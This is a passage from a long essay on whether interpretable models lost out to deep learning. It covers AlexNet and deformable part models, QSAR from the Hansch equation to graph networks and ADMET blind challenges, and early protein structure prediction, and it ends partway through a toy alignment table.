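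The design change they ranked as most important was to use max(0, x) as the output function of each unit, as in the toy ozone network, instead of the standard smooth S-shaped curves. On a small test, a network with this function reached the same training error in a sixth as many passes through the data. To stop 60 million weights from memorising the training set, they cut random patches out of each image and mirrored them, which multiplied the number of examples by 2,048, though the copies were very similar. They also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step, so that no unit can rely on particular others. Other refinements added around a point of accuracy each. Depth also mattered. Removing any one of the middle layers lowered top-1 accuracy (the share of images where the first guess is right) by about two points, even though none of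 these layers held more than 1% of the weights.

The 96 filters in the first layer of the trained network act directly on pixels, so they can be drawn as small pictures. Most are edge detectors at various angles and scales, and the rest are blobs of colour. The network had learned something close to the bottom layer of SIFT and HOG. Filters in higher layers are harder to read because they act on the outputs of other filters. Even so, the gap in readability between AlexNet and the Fisher vector classifiers it outperformed is smaller than it looks, because a set of those classifiers could easily have more weights than AlexNet.

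### How vision researchers took it

Around the time of the contest, the leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and collaborators. According to Krizhevsky and colleagues, it was rejected because a neural network provided no insight into how to design a vision system. The objection had some force, since a researcher who found that a new feature improved recognition had learned something about images, whereas training a network gave no comparable insight.

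*Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history of the rivalry between neural and symbolic AI, draws on an interview with a vision researcher who remembered the workshop in Florence where the 2012 results came out. In the researcher's account, a student nobody knew turned up with a huge black box that beat everyone. Someone asked whether the model could cope if the object moved within the picture, and LeCun answered from the audience. Li then asked LeCun whether these networks differed fundamentally from those of the 1980s, and he said they were the same.

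One person's memory after six years is weak evidence of how a whole field felt, but the contest entries support it. In 2013 the vast majority of the 24 teams used deep convolutional networks, and in 2014 almost all of the 36 teams did. Detection changed a little more slowly. The 2013 detection winner, a team from Amsterdam, still relied on hand-designed colour features and used a neural network only to rescore the results.

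The image recognition methods that AlexNet beat also learned from data and were not symbolic. They differed from AlexNet mainly in that people had designed their features. Cardon and colleagues present the shift to deep learning as the comeback of an approach that the symbolic side of AI had long mocked, made possible by massive data and computing power. That account fits AI in general better than image recognition.

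The roboticist Stan Birchfield wrote in the preface to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) that deep learning had "eclipsed nearly all of the old methods". Yet 29 of the 44 chapters in the textbook, which Birchfield produced with an AI model in a month, cover methods from before 2010. Many of these deal with camera geometry, such as how to correct lens distortion or recover depth from two views, where the equations describe what the camera does.

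### Which part of the part model failed?

AlexNet classified whole images, so it didn't compete directly with part models. A direct comparison came with R-CNN, a detector developed by Ross Girshick and colleagues at Berkeley. Girshick had also worked on the part model. R-CNN uses a separate method to propose image regions that might contain an object, runs each region through a network like AlexNet, and passes the resulting features to a linear classifier.

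On PASCAL VOC 2007, R-CNN scored a mean average precision of 58.5, and the best-known version of the part model scored 33.7. This measure runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. On these scores alone, the readable structure may have held the part model back. Girshick, Iandola and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks* by keeping the part model and replacing its HOG features with features from a network trained on ImageNet.

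| Detector | Features | Number of parts | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part model | HOG | 0 | 25.2 |
| Part model | HOG | 8 | 33.7 |
| Part model | Learned | 0 | 43.3 |
| Part model | Learned | 8 | 44.4 |
| Part model | Learned, each spread to neighbouring cells | 0 | 45.2 |
| R-CNN, network not retrained for detection | Learned | – | 44.2 |
| R-CNN, retrained | Learned, with two further layers | – | 54.2 |
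| R-CNN, retrained, with corrected boxes | Learned, with two further layers | – | 58.5 |

With learned features, the part model gained almost 11 points and matched the version of R-CNN that used comparable features. It was also about 20 times faster. So the hand-designed features account for a large share of the gap, and the structure of root, parts and springs accounts for little or none of it. R-CNN's remaining lead came from retraining the network on detection, extra layers and a step that corrected the bounding boxes. Girshick and colleagues hadn't retrained the network under their part model, though they saw no obstacle in principle to doing so.

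But the table also shows why researchers had little reason to keep the readable parts. Adding eight parts raised the score by 8.5 points on HOG features, but by only about one point on learned features. Some of the learned features already responded to a cat's head or a person's face, so the network was detecting parts before the part model was applied. When Girshick and colleagues removed the explicit parts and let each learned feature shift by a cell, the score went up slightly.

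The paper's title refers to a proof that any deformable part model can be rewritten exactly as a convolutional network. Sliding the root and part filters over the features is a convolution. Finding the best place for a part is a form of pooling, the operation by which convolutional networks summarise neighbouring outputs. Ordinary max pooling takes the highest value within a fixed window, so that moving inside the window costs nothing and moving outside it is forbidden. The part model takes the highest value after subtracting the spring's penalty, so it has a soft window whose shape training can adjust. For the head in the example above, this operation returns 2. A further convolution adds up the root and the shifted parts, and a final maximum picks the best template. (The proof doesn't extend to models in which parts constrain one another in loops, since finding the best arrangement then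 takes repeated approximation.)

A part model is thus a neural network with an unusually strict layout, and that layout made it readable. Other researchers tried to keep some of the layout while training the whole network together. *End-to-End Integration of a Convolutional Network, Deformable Parts Model and Non-Maximum Suppression* (2014) adds a layer with spring penalties on top of a convolutional network. *Deformable Part-based Fully Convolutional Network for Object Detection* (2017) describes a detector that splits each region into movable parts with little extra computation. In both, the convolutional filters beneath the part layer are as opaque as those in any other deep network.

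### Networks built to be easier to read

Later researchers designed image networks to be readable. BagNets, which Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge published in 2019, use only small patches of an image. A BagNet computes the evidence for each class from every patch separately and averages the results, so a person can see exactly how much each patch contributed. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, in images of 224 × 224, its top-5 accuracy on ImageNet was 87.6%, about five points below the ordinary ResNet-50 on which it was based. With patches of 17 × 17 pixels it roughly matched AlexNet. These results were surprising because a BagNet does not use the spatial arrangement of the patches. The patch scores also exposed some poor reasons for correct answers. For example, a patch showing fingers against a green background counted as evidence for a tench, a fish that anglers often hold up in photographs.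 How the network computes the evidence from each patch remains opaque.

Prototype networks explain a classification by comparing the image with examples. ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues published in 2019, stores patches from training images, ten for each class in their main experiment, and scores a new image by how closely its own patches resemble them. It might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and wing look like the head and wing in stored patches. On a standard set of 200 bird species, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same network without prototypes, and with some base networks it lost no accuracy. Its weak point is the similarity score, which an ordinary deep network computes. In 2021, Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that compressing an image, a change that people can hardly see, could greatly alter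 which patches the network treated as similar.

B-cos networks, by Moritz Böhle, Mario Fritz and Bernt Schiele (2022), shrink each unit's usual weighted sum unless the pattern of inputs closely matches the pattern of weights. The match is measured by the cosine of the angle between them. At the usual setting, a cosine of 0.5 halves the output and a cosine of 1 leaves it unchanged. Training therefore favours weights that look like the inputs they respond to. For any one image, the whole network is also exactly equivalent to a weighted sum with one weight for each pixel and colour, and these weights tend to look like the object when drawn. On ImageNet, a B-cos ResNet-50 comes within about a percentage point of the ordinary version's accuracy.

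That is a small loss of accuracy, but the design explains less than a part model did. The pixel weights summarise the computation faithfully, which a saliency map may not do, but they differ for every image and leave out the intermediate steps. Concept bottleneck networks, which must predict named attributes before they predict a class, expose more of those steps. Designs that expose more of their reasoning in human terms have tended to lose more accuracy, although three designs tested on different data are weak evidence for a rule.

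The leading image models of 2025 and 2026 are opaque, and they are more accurate than B-cos networks. Meta's DINOv3 (2025) has about 7 billion weights and was trained on some 1.7 billion images without labels. Its top-1 accuracy on ImageNet is about 88%, against about 80% for good B-cos networks trained on ImageNet alone. Most of that gap is not due to interpretability, since an ordinary ResNet-50 with modern training on ImageNet's 1.2 million images gets only about 81%. Meta's researchers obtained the 88% by freezing the network and training a linear classifier on its features, the same final step that was used in 2010.

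## Chemistry: predicting a molecule's activity from its structure

A medicinal chemist can draw a promising molecule in a minute but may need weeks to make it, so since the 1960s chemists have fitted models that predict what a molecule will do from its structure. This work is called quantitative structure-activity relationships, or QSAR. Some models predict potency, meaning how small an amount of a drug produces a given effect. Others predict how the body absorbs, distributes, metabolises and excretes a molecule, and how toxic it is (together abbreviated as ADMET). Neural networks have taken the top places in recent contests on absorption and metabolism. For potency, and on many small datasets, hand-designed features are still about as good as learned ones, although image researchers gave up hand-designed features more than a decade ago. Most models that use these features are still opaque,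 because chemists had replaced their readable equations with less readable statistical methods before deep learning arrived.

### The Hansch equation

In the early 1960s Corwin Hansch, a chemist at Pomona College in California, and Toshio Fujita, a visitor from Kyoto, proposed that a drug's potency depends mainly on how oily it is and how its electrons are distributed. The usual form of their equation is:

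log(1/C) = −k₁π² + k₂π + k₃σ + k₄

The equation applies to a series of molecules that share a core and differ in a group of atoms attached to it. C is the concentration that produces a fixed effect, so a rise of one unit in log(1/C) means a tenfold gain in potency. π measures how much the group adds to the molecule's oiliness. To find it, chemists shake the molecule with water and octanol, an oily alcohol, and measure P, the ratio of its concentration in octanol to its concentration in water. π is log P for the molecule minus log P for the same molecule with a hydrogen atom in place of the group. σ measures how strongly the group pulls electrons towards itself. Louis Hammett had tabulated it for many groups in the 1930s. Chemists estimate the four coefficients by regression on measured potencies.

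In 1968 Hansch and Eric Lien fitted the equation to 22 compounds that block the effects of adrenaline and differ only in the groups on a benzene ring. They needed no squared term:

log(1/C) = 1.22π − 1.59σ + 7.89

Here is what it predicts for three groups in the position opposite the molecule's side chain:

| Group | π | σ | Predicted log(1/C) | Potency relative to hydrogen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
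| Hydrogen | 0 | 0 | 7.89 | 1 |
| Chlorine | 0.71 | 0.23 | 7.89 + 0.87 − 0.37 = 8.39 | about 3 |
| Methyl | 0.56 | −0.17 | 7.89 + 0.68 + 0.27 = 8.84 | about 9 |

Chlorine is oilier than methyl, yet methyl gives the more potent drug. In the equation, the coefficient 1.22 means that oilier groups raise potency, and −1.59 means that groups which pull electrons out of the ring lower it. Chlorine pulls electrons out, while methyl pushes them in. A chemist looking for a more potent compound should therefore try groups that are oily and donate electrons. The negative coefficient is also a clue to how the drug works. It fits a mechanism in which the molecule loses its bromine atom and becomes a positively charged ion before it attaches to its target, since extra electrons in the ring would stabilise that charge. The constant, 7.89, is the predicted potency of the plain molecule. Predictions were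 typically off by a factor of about 1.7, which is close enough to choose what to make next.

The squared term matters when a drug must cross membranes to reach its target. A molecule that isn't oily enough can't enter the first membrane, and one that is too oily gets stuck there, so potency rises with π, peaks at π = k₂/2k₁ and then falls. For barbiturates and other sedatives, Hansch found the peak near a log P of 2, which means the molecule is 100 times as concentrated in octanol as in water. That value became a rule of thumb for drugs that act on the brain. In Lipton's terms, a Hansch equation is simulatable and decomposable, and unlike the weights in many regressions, its coefficients refer to quantities that chemists can measure without the model.

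### Free-Wilson analysis and CoMFA

Spencer Free and James Wilson, at the drug company Smith Kline & French, published a method in 1964 that needs neither π nor σ. It assigns a base value to the core and a fixed contribution to each group at each position, then adds these up. In a later fit of this kind to the 22 adrenaline blockers, the plain molecule has a value of 7.82. A methyl group opposite the side chain adds 1.26, which is an 18-fold gain in potency, while the same group one place along the ring adds 0.45, or about threefold. A chemist can use these figures without knowing the reason for them. But the method can't estimate the effect of a group that was absent from the training molecules, whereas the Hansch equation can, because reference tables list π and σ for hundreds of groups.

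Comparative molecular field analysis (CoMFA), which Richard Cramer and colleagues introduced in 1988, works with three-dimensional shapes. A program overlays a set of molecules inside a grid and calculates how strongly each molecule would attract or repel a small charged probe at each grid point. Regression then gives every point a weight. There are thousands of weights, too many to read as a list, but each has a position in space, so the program can draw them as coloured regions around a molecule. By convention, green marks places where extra bulk raises activity. The drawing depends on how the chemist aligned the molecules, and there may be several defensible alignments.

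*Predicting Potent Compounds Using a Conditional Variational Autoencoder* notes that these methods derive linear models for compounds with closely related structures. That limit hurt them more than the accuracy of any competing method did. By the 1990s, automated laboratories could test many thousands of unrelated compounds, which have no common core and so no list of groups to compare.

### Fingerprints and forests

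Chemists now needed features they could compute for any molecule. The most durable is the extended-connectivity fingerprint, or ECFP, which David Rogers and Mathew Hahn described in full in 2010. It builds on a procedure that Harry Morgan devised in 1965, so many chemists call it the Morgan fingerprint.

The program ignores most hydrogens and gives every other atom a number based on properties such as its element, its charge and how many neighbours it has. In ethanol, CH₃–CH₂–OH, the two carbons and the oxygen each get a different number. In the next round, the program combines each atom's number with its neighbours' numbers and the types of bond between them, then uses a fixed formula to turn the result into a new number. The new numbers represent larger fragments: the CH₃ with its neighbour, the OH with its neighbour, and the middle atom with both. The common version, ECFP4, stops after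 a second round, which reaches atoms two bonds away. In a molecule as small as ethanol, the second round adds no new fragments.

To get a list of fixed length, the program divides each fragment's number by that length, say 2,048, and uses the remainder as a position. If a fragment's number were 1,234,567,890, it would go to position 722, which would then hold a 1 (or, in the counting version, the number of times the fragment occurs). Another fragment can land on the same position, and then nobody can tell from the list which of the two the molecule contains. Money-Kyrle, Dablander and colleagues (2026), in *On Improving Graph Neural Networks for QSAR by Pre-training on Extended-Connectivity Fingerprints*, suspect that such collisions sometimes also harm predictions. A version that gives common fragments their own positions predicted oiliness better than the ordinary version did.

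A fingerprint without collisions is readable because a chemist can draw the fragment behind each position. A linear model on such fingerprints would amount to a Free-Wilson analysis for all of chemistry. But linear models miss cases where one fragment matters only in the presence of another, and chemists moved to support vector machines and, after Vladimir Svetnik and colleagues at Merck introduced them to QSAR in 2003, to random forests. A forest trained on fingerprints today may have 300 trees, and it fully merits the F that Breiman gave random forests for interpretability. A chemist can still find out which fragments contributed most to the forest's predictions, but this is a post-hoc explanation and lacks the signs and sizes that made Hansch's coefficients useful.

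### The Merck and Tox21 contests

In 2012 Merck put 15 of its datasets on Kaggle and offered $40,000 in prizes. Each dataset had about 2,000 to 50,000 molecules, with measurements of either their potency against a particular protein or an ADMET property. Merck had measured the test molecules later than the training molecules, which made the contest resemble real use. A team led by George Dahl, a student of Geoffrey Hinton's, won with deep neural networks a few weeks after the AlexNet result.

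In a 2015 follow-up, Junshui Ma and colleagues at Merck, together with Dahl, found one group of training settings that worked well enough on every dataset that chemists wouldn't have to tune each network. Networks trained with these settings beat random forests on most of the contest data. On 15 further Merck datasets, the average R² (here the squared correlation between predicted and measured values, which is 1 for perfect predictions) rose from 0.36 with forests to 0.41 with networks, a real but fairly small gain. Both methods used the same inputs, which counted how often two kinds of atom occur a given number of bonds apart. As with the first neural speech recognisers, the network replaced a component that was already opaque, here the random forest, and kept the features that experts had designed.

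The next contest, the Tox21 Data Challenge of 2014–2015, established deep learning's reputation in the field. *Measuring AI Progress in Drug Discovery* (Ebner, Bartmann and colleagues, 2025) calls it drug discovery's "ImageNet moment". US government agencies supplied 12,060 training molecules and 647 test molecules, with results from twelve laboratory tests related to toxicity. Many of the test molecules had no close relative in the training data. The score was the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen active molecule above a randomly chosen inactive one, averaged over the twelve laboratory tests. Random guessing scores 0.5. The winner, DeepTox, was a large ensemble of neural networks that worked from chemical descriptors.

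Ebner and colleagues rebuilt the contest with its original test molecules and ran newer and older methods on it:

| Model | Input | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| DeepTox, the 2015 winner | Descriptors | 0.846 |
| Self-normalizing network, a 2017 design | Descriptors | 0.844 |
| Random forest | Descriptors | 0.829 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | Descriptors | 0.823 |
| Chemprop, a graph network | Molecular graph and descriptors | 0.815 |
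| GIN, a graph network | Molecular graph | 0.811 |

DeepTox's lead over a well-tuned forest is under two points, a much less dramatic result than AlexNet's. The forest is a modern one, so this doesn't show how the forests of 2015 ranked. More surprisingly, ten years of newer designs have not improved on the contest's winner. Few people noticed, because later benchmark collections altered the data. One influential version cut the training set by a third or more and used a different set of 783 test molecules. Another, built on that version, counts untested molecules as inactive. Scores on these versions therefore can't be compared with scores from the contest.

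### Networks on molecular graphs

Chemprop and GIN treat a molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as links, and learn their own features by message passing instead of using a fingerprint. Each atom starts with numbers that describe it, and in each round the network updates them using the numbers of neighbouring atoms. After several rounds, the network combines all the atoms' numbers into one description of the molecule, which ordinary layers use to make the prediction.

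A simplified version uses one number per non-hydrogen atom. Carbon starts at 1 and oxygen at 3, and in each round every atom adds half the sum of its neighbours' numbers to its own. In ethanol, the first round takes the CH₃ carbon from 1 to 1.5, the CH₂ carbon from 1 to 3 and the oxygen from 3 to 3.5. The second round takes them to 3, 5.5 and 5, for a total of 13.5. The CH₃ carbon's number now depends on the oxygen, two bonds away. Dimethyl ether, CH₃–O–CH₃, has the same atoms in a different order, and the same rule gives it a total of 15.5, so a later layer can tell the two molecules apart.

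A graph network follows nearly the same procedure as ECFP, gathering information from the same neighbourhoods, one bond further in each round. ECFP uses a fixed formula that keeps fragments distinct, while a graph network has hundreds of numbers per atom and learns the weights that mix them. It can therefore learn that two fragments behave alike, even though a fingerprint treats them as unrelated positions. However, the network's numbers no longer correspond to fragments that anyone could draw. Chemprop passes its messages along bonds in one direction at a time, so that information doesn't bounce back and forth between two atoms.

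### What pretraining has added

A typical drug project has measured only a few hundred or a few thousand molecules, which gives a network little data for learning features. The standard remedy is to pretrain the network on a general task with millions of molecules and then reuse what it learned. Pretraining has worked very well for images and text, but its results in chemistry have been poor, with one exception.

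*Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models for Molecular Representation Learning* (Praski, Adamczyk and Czech, 2025) compared 24 pretrained networks and four fingerprints on 25 datasets. Praski and colleagues froze each network and trained the same simple classifiers on the features it produced. Only one network, CheMeleon, was reliably better than the ECFP fingerprint. Nine methods, including seven networks, were practically equivalent to ECFP, and the rest were worse. CheMeleon beat ECFP on 12 datasets, tied on 11 and lost on two, with an average AUC of 81.2% against 80.0%. On 11 further datasets from outside both benchmark collections, it won seven and lost none. However, its expected advantage on a new dataset was about 0.7 of a point, and Praski and colleagues could not tell whether it was better in practice or only as good.

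CheMeleon had learned to predict Mordred descriptors, a large collection of molecular properties defined by chemists. The three other networks that ranked above ECFP on average had also trained on expert descriptors. Networks that had learned to fill in missing atoms or to match two views of the same molecule mostly did worse than ECFP. Money-Kyrle and colleagues got a similar result when they trained graph networks to predict a molecule's ECFP, then used the networks' features on six ADMET tasks with test molecules unlike the training ones. These features did better than ECFP on five of the six tasks, but worse at predicting how strongly molecules bind to two proteins. So the most successful pretraining in this field has largely taught networks the old hand-designed features.

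Freezing the networks may understate their performance, since retraining all the weights for each task can help. But frozen networks are still a fair test of the claim that pretraining makes up for scarce data. *The Few-Shot Unreliability of Molecular Foundation Models*, by Wijaya and Babaei, tested that claim with three pretrained models and between 10 and 1,000 training molecules. The frozen features performed worse than Morgan fingerprints at every training set size, and the gap widened as the training set grew.

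### Blind challenges in 2025 and 2026

Anyone who compares methods on old, public data can choose settings that favour the method they prefer. Blind tests prevent this, and they had long served the protein folding field well. At the end of 2021, *AI meeting report* (Warr, 2021) noted that blind contests on bioactivity had produced no "AlphaFold moment", a reference to the program that had just transformed protein folding research.

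The first large blind challenge of 2025 used unpublished data from a coronavirus drug discovery project. MacDermott-Opeskin, Scheen and colleagues describe it in *A Computational Community Blind Challenge on Pan-Coronavirus Drug Discovery Data*. Entrants had to predict molecules' potency against a key enzyme of two coronaviruses, the position in which the molecules bind to it, and several ADMET properties (absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity). *Deep Learning vs Classical Methods in Potency and ADME Prediction*, a paper by one group of entrants, concluded that older methods were still highly competitive for potency, while deep learning was clearly better for absorption and metabolism.

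Potency is hard to learn, largely regardless of the model, because it depends on how a molecule fits one particular protein, and neither a fingerprint nor a graph describes the protein. Standard tests of potency models are also easy. *Large-Scale Predictions of Compound Potency with Original and Modified Activity Classes* reports that copying the potency of the most similar training molecule is about as accurate as using a deep network. Janela and Bajorath (2023), in *Rationalizing general limitations in assessing and comparing methods for compound potency prediction*, traced the problem to the many test molecules of middling potency, which nearly any method predicts well. Similar scores on such a test are weak evidence that the methods are equally good at finding the rare potent molecule.

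In the ADMET part, the company Inductive Bio came first, with access to proprietary data. *ChemProp multi-task models for predicting ADME properties in the Polaris challenge* (2025) describes the entry that came second among 39 participants, a Chemprop model trained on public data for more than 55 related tasks at once. Chupakhin and DiBella came third with an entry that started from expert features. In *Descriptor-First Approach for ADMET Prediction in the PolarisHub Antiviral Challenge*, they describe selecting mechanistic, physicochemical, fragment and metabolic descriptors from a commercial program, and they credit their result more to careful choice of features than to elaborate modelling. But their model was not interpretable, because its inputs included the outputs of other trained models and its predictor was TabPFN, a neural network pretrained for tabular data.

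A larger contest followed, with data on over 7,000 molecules from the biotechnology company Expansion Therapeutics. Entrants were given molecules from earlier in a drug project and had to predict nine ADMET properties of later ones (OpenADMET, *Blind Challenges*). More than 370 took part. Inductive Bio won again, with an ensemble of graph networks that it first trained on data pooled by partner companies and then fine-tuned on the contest's molecules (Collaborative Drug Discovery, *Applying a Focused Modeling Strategy in the OpenADMET ExpansionRx Blind Challenge*, 2026). Merck came second with a Chemprop ensemble trained on 40 properties together (Collaborative Drug Discovery, *Applying Real-World Drug Discovery Experience in the OpenADMET ExpansionRx Blind Challenge*, 2026). Another entrant, Patsnap, counted 18 teams in the top 20 that used Chemprop.

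These rankings are good evidence for graph networks on ADMET, but they mix the effect of the model with the effect of the data. When Inductive Bio retrained its models without outside data, the errors rose for every property. Merck could add some 700,000 of its own molecules, which reduced the error for solubility and for one measure of how cells pump a drug back out. But its models predicted oiliness and permeability better without the extra molecules, at least partly because laboratories measure these properties in different ways. The company deepmirror, in fourth place, found that ensembles of decision trees matched or beat graph networks on permeability and clearance (how fast the liver breaks a drug down). Its clearance models improved further when it added predicted oiliness, Hansch's variable, as an input.

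Some of the expert's work had moved from the model to the data. Inductive Bio's team noticed an odd cluster of solubility values among the first 1,800 or so molecules. They guessed that the laboratory had first tested concentrations up to only about 100 micromolar, and later up to 300, so the clustered values recorded the upper limit of the early tests rather than the molecules' actual solubility. Replacing those values with a higher estimate reduced the error on the final test.

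### Dataset size and similarity

If networks need data to learn features, their advantage should shrink on small datasets, as it did in one replication. The biotechnology company Biogen had reported that graph networks beat random forests on its internal data, which included measurements of breakdown by human liver enzymes for 22,822 molecules. Blopig's *Predicting ADME Properties with Machine Learning* (2026) reports a student's repeat of the comparison on the public part of the data, which had 3,087 molecules for that property. A graph network without expert descriptors did about as well as a forest on three properties and worse on a fourth, though one that also received descriptors still beat the forest.

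The same student then removed descriptors from a boosted-tree model one after another. With all 48 families of descriptors, the model's average R² was 0.42, and with only the best two it was still 0.36. One describes how electric charge is spread over the molecule's surface, and the other describes how much each part of the surface contributes to oiliness, the same two kinds of property Hansch had used sixty years earlier.

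The trees' lead on public benchmarks depends heavily on how closely the test molecules resemble the training molecules. *Do Larger Models Really Win in Drug Discovery?* (Guo and Ding, 2026) compared methods on 26 properties, using two measures of accuracy for each. It split the molecules in three ways: at random, by scaffold (keeping molecules with the same ring framework together), and by clusters of similar structure. The similarity figures come from one of the datasets, and a value of 1 means an identical fingerprint.

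| Division of the molecules | Average similarity to the nearest training molecule | Comparisons won by older methods | Comparisons won by neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.80 | 38 of 52 | 13 of 52 |
| By scaffold | 0.70 | 25 of 52 | 26 of 52 |
| By cluster | 0.46 | 11 of 52 | 40 of 52 |

The older methods were mostly random forests of 300 trees trained on fingerprints or descriptors. When the training data contain a close relative of the test molecule, a forest can use the fragments they share to predict a similar value. That advantage disappears for unfamiliar molecules, and the networks' smoother features seem to generalize better to them. A drug project that keeps moving to new structures is closer to the cases in the lower rows of the table, and the results of the two blind challenges also favor networks for ADMET.

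But the counts exaggerate the networks' advantage. Guo and Ding scored each network at the point in training when it did best on the test molecules, which nobody could know in real use. When they instead averaged the scores from the last three passes through the data, the networks won less often. The margins were also tiny. On the toxicity tasks with clustered molecules, the older methods still had a slightly higher average score than the networks. More data did not help the networks much. In four tasks with training sets from 500 molecules upwards, the forests remained competitive at every size. This is hard to reconcile with the Biogen result. The difference may be due to how the test molecules were chosen, since Biogen tested its models on later compounds and the public data have no dates.

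Guo and Ding also tested a readable method, which is rare in these benchmarks. They asked two large language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to write rules that add or subtract points for particular fragments, much as Free and Wilson did, and then applied the rules unchanged to the test molecules. In one version the rules also drew on patterns in the training data. The rules were much less accurate than the other models, winning only three of the 156 comparisons. On toxicity, using a measure that rewards ranking toxic molecules first, they scored 0.38 with the random division, against 0.64 for the best older methods. With the clustered division, where the test molecules were less like the training data, the gap was less than half as wide, at 0.33 against 0.44, because a fragment that damages cells does so in unfamiliar molecules too.

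### What regulators ask for

A drug company that uses a model to decide which molecule to make next doesn't have to justify the prediction to anyone outside the company. The US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on AI excluded drug discovery. But a company does have to justify a prediction it offers a regulator in place of an experiment.

In 2004 the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five principles for QSAR models used in regulation. A model should have a defined endpoint, meaning the exact property it predicts, an unambiguous algorithm, a domain of applicability, meaning the kinds of molecule it is meant for, and measures of how well it fits and predicts. The fifth principle is "a mechanistic interpretation, if possible". A Hansch equation meets this almost automatically. But some useful models have no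 known mechanism, and the OECD's 2007 guidance allows for this. It also allows chemists to propose a mechanism after they have fitted the model. In practice, the domain of applicability can be harder for a neural network to meet than mechanistic interpretation, because a network will give a confident answer for a molecule unlike any in its training data.

Similarly, the European chemicals law REACH lets a company submit a QSAR prediction instead of a test result if the model is scientifically valid, the substance falls within the model's domain, the result suits the purpose and the documentation is adequate. In 2023 the OECD added a framework for regulators to check individual predictions as well as models. Neither REACH nor the framework rules out neural networks, but a company has less to explain if it can point to a molecular fragment and a known reaction.

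ICH M7, an international guideline on impurities in medicines that might damage DNA, gives readable models their clearest protection. It calls for manufacturers to run two QSAR models on each impurity, one based on expert rules and one statistical. A typical rule flags a nitro group on an aromatic ring, which cells can convert into a substance that reacts with DNA. If neither model finds a warning sign, the manufacturer can normally skip the laboratory test. A human expert may review the predictions and overrule them with reasons. A deep network could serve as the statistical model, but the guideline would still require the rule-based one, however accurate the network became.

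## Protein structure prediction: from physics and evolution to AlphaFold

Deep learning beat earlier methods more decisively in protein structure prediction than in any of the chemistry contests. A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually a few hundred, of 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can read the sequence quickly and cheaply, but finding the shape by experiment takes months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports about 100,000 unique proteins with known structures, against billions of known sequences. For fifty years researchers tried to compute the shape from the sequence, using physics, the known structures of related proteins and patterns of evolution, and much of what they built was interpretable. AlphaFold 2, which Jumper and colleagues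 developed at Google's AI company DeepMind, beat every rival in 2020, though it kept much of the older knowledge.

### The CASP contest and its score

Since 1994 the field has had a blind test, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), held every two years. As *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* explains, experimenters who have solved a protein's structure, or are about to, give the organisers its sequence before they publish. Teams submit predicted structures, and independent assessors compare these with the experimental ones. The 2026 round had 269 registered groups.

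The usual score is the global distance test, GDT. A program lays the predicted chain over the experimental one as closely as it can, then measures how far each residue (each amino acid in the chain) is from its true position. Distances are in ångströms (Å), ten-billionths of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. If P₁ is the percentage of residues within 1 Å, P₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on, then:

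GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Suppose a prediction for a 200-residue protein puts 120 residues within 1 Å, 160 within 2 Å, 184 within 4 Å and 196 within 8 Å. The percentages are 60, 80, 92 and 98, and their average, the GDT, is 82.5. One badly misplaced loop lowers this score only a little. By convention, a prediction that scores above about 90 is considered comparable to an experimental structure, since two experiments on the same protein also differ slightly.

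### Energy functions, relatives and fragments

The most principled older approach was to simulate the physics. An energy function adds up terms for stretched bonds, twisted angles, crowded atoms and electric charges, and the program searches for the shape with the lowest total. Each term has a physical meaning, so a chemist can check which terms favour one shape over another.

The electrical term shows why this was hard. For two charges q₁ and q₂ that are r ångströms apart, it is about 332 × q₁q₂/(εr) kilocalories per mole, where ε measures how much the surroundings weaken the force. A positively charged lysine 4 Å from a negatively charged glutamate contributes −1 kilocalorie per mole in water, where ε is about 80, but −21 in the dry interior of a protein, where modellers often set ε to 4. A typical folded protein is only 5 to 15 kilocalories per mole more stable than the unfolded chain,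 so a modest error in one such term can change the predicted shape.

Simulation can work with enough computing power. In 2011 Kresten Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues at D. E. Shaw Research used a purpose-built supercomputer to simulate 12 small proteins, of 10 to 80 residues, as they folded and unfolded, and most reached shapes close to the experimental ones. Simulating the folding of larger proteins remained infeasible. According to *Starting at Go*, a history of the problem, it gradually became clear that physics alone would not give atomic accuracy, and by around 2010 researchers were turning to statistical methods inspired by biology.

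Modelling a protein on a known relative was more practical. Evolution preserves a protein's shape longer than its sequence, so a program could align a new sequence with that of a relative whose structure was known, copy the backbone, and rebuild the parts that differed. A biologist could trace each part of the model to the structure it came from. But the method needed a relative of known structure, so it could not predict a shape that nobody had seen.

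Rosetta, from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, was the best-known method for proteins without a usable relative. For each short stretch of the sequence, typically three or nine residues, it collected fragments of known structures with similar local sequences. It then started from a stretched-out chain, inserted a random fragment, and recalculated a score. It kept the fragment if the score improved. If the score got worse by Δ, it kept the fragment with probability exp(−Δ/T), where a higher T made it accept bad moves more often. After thousands of runs, it kept the best shapes and refined them with a more detailed energy function.

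Rosetta scored structures using terms a person could read. Some were physical, and others were statistics from known structures, such as how often leucine is buried in the interior. In 2004, at the sixth CASP, Rosetta predicted one small protein to within 1.5 Å of the crystal structure. Baker Lab's *The first close to atomic-level resolution, blind ab initio structure prediction* calls this the first result of its kind. Such successes remained rare because the number of possible shapes grows enormously with the length of the chain.

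### Reading contacts from evolution

The most successful interpretable method used evolutionary data instead of physics to predict which residues touch in the folded protein. When two residues touch, a mutation in one can spoil the fit and a mutation in the other can restore it, so over millions of years the two positions tend to change together. To find such pairs, researchers build a multiple sequence alignment, a table with one row for each related protein and one column for each position.

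Here is a toy alignment of 50 sequences with three positions, each of which is either K (lysine, positively charged) or E (glutamate, negatively charged). Position 2 touches positions 1 and 3, which are far apart.

| Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Number of sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | K | E | 16 |
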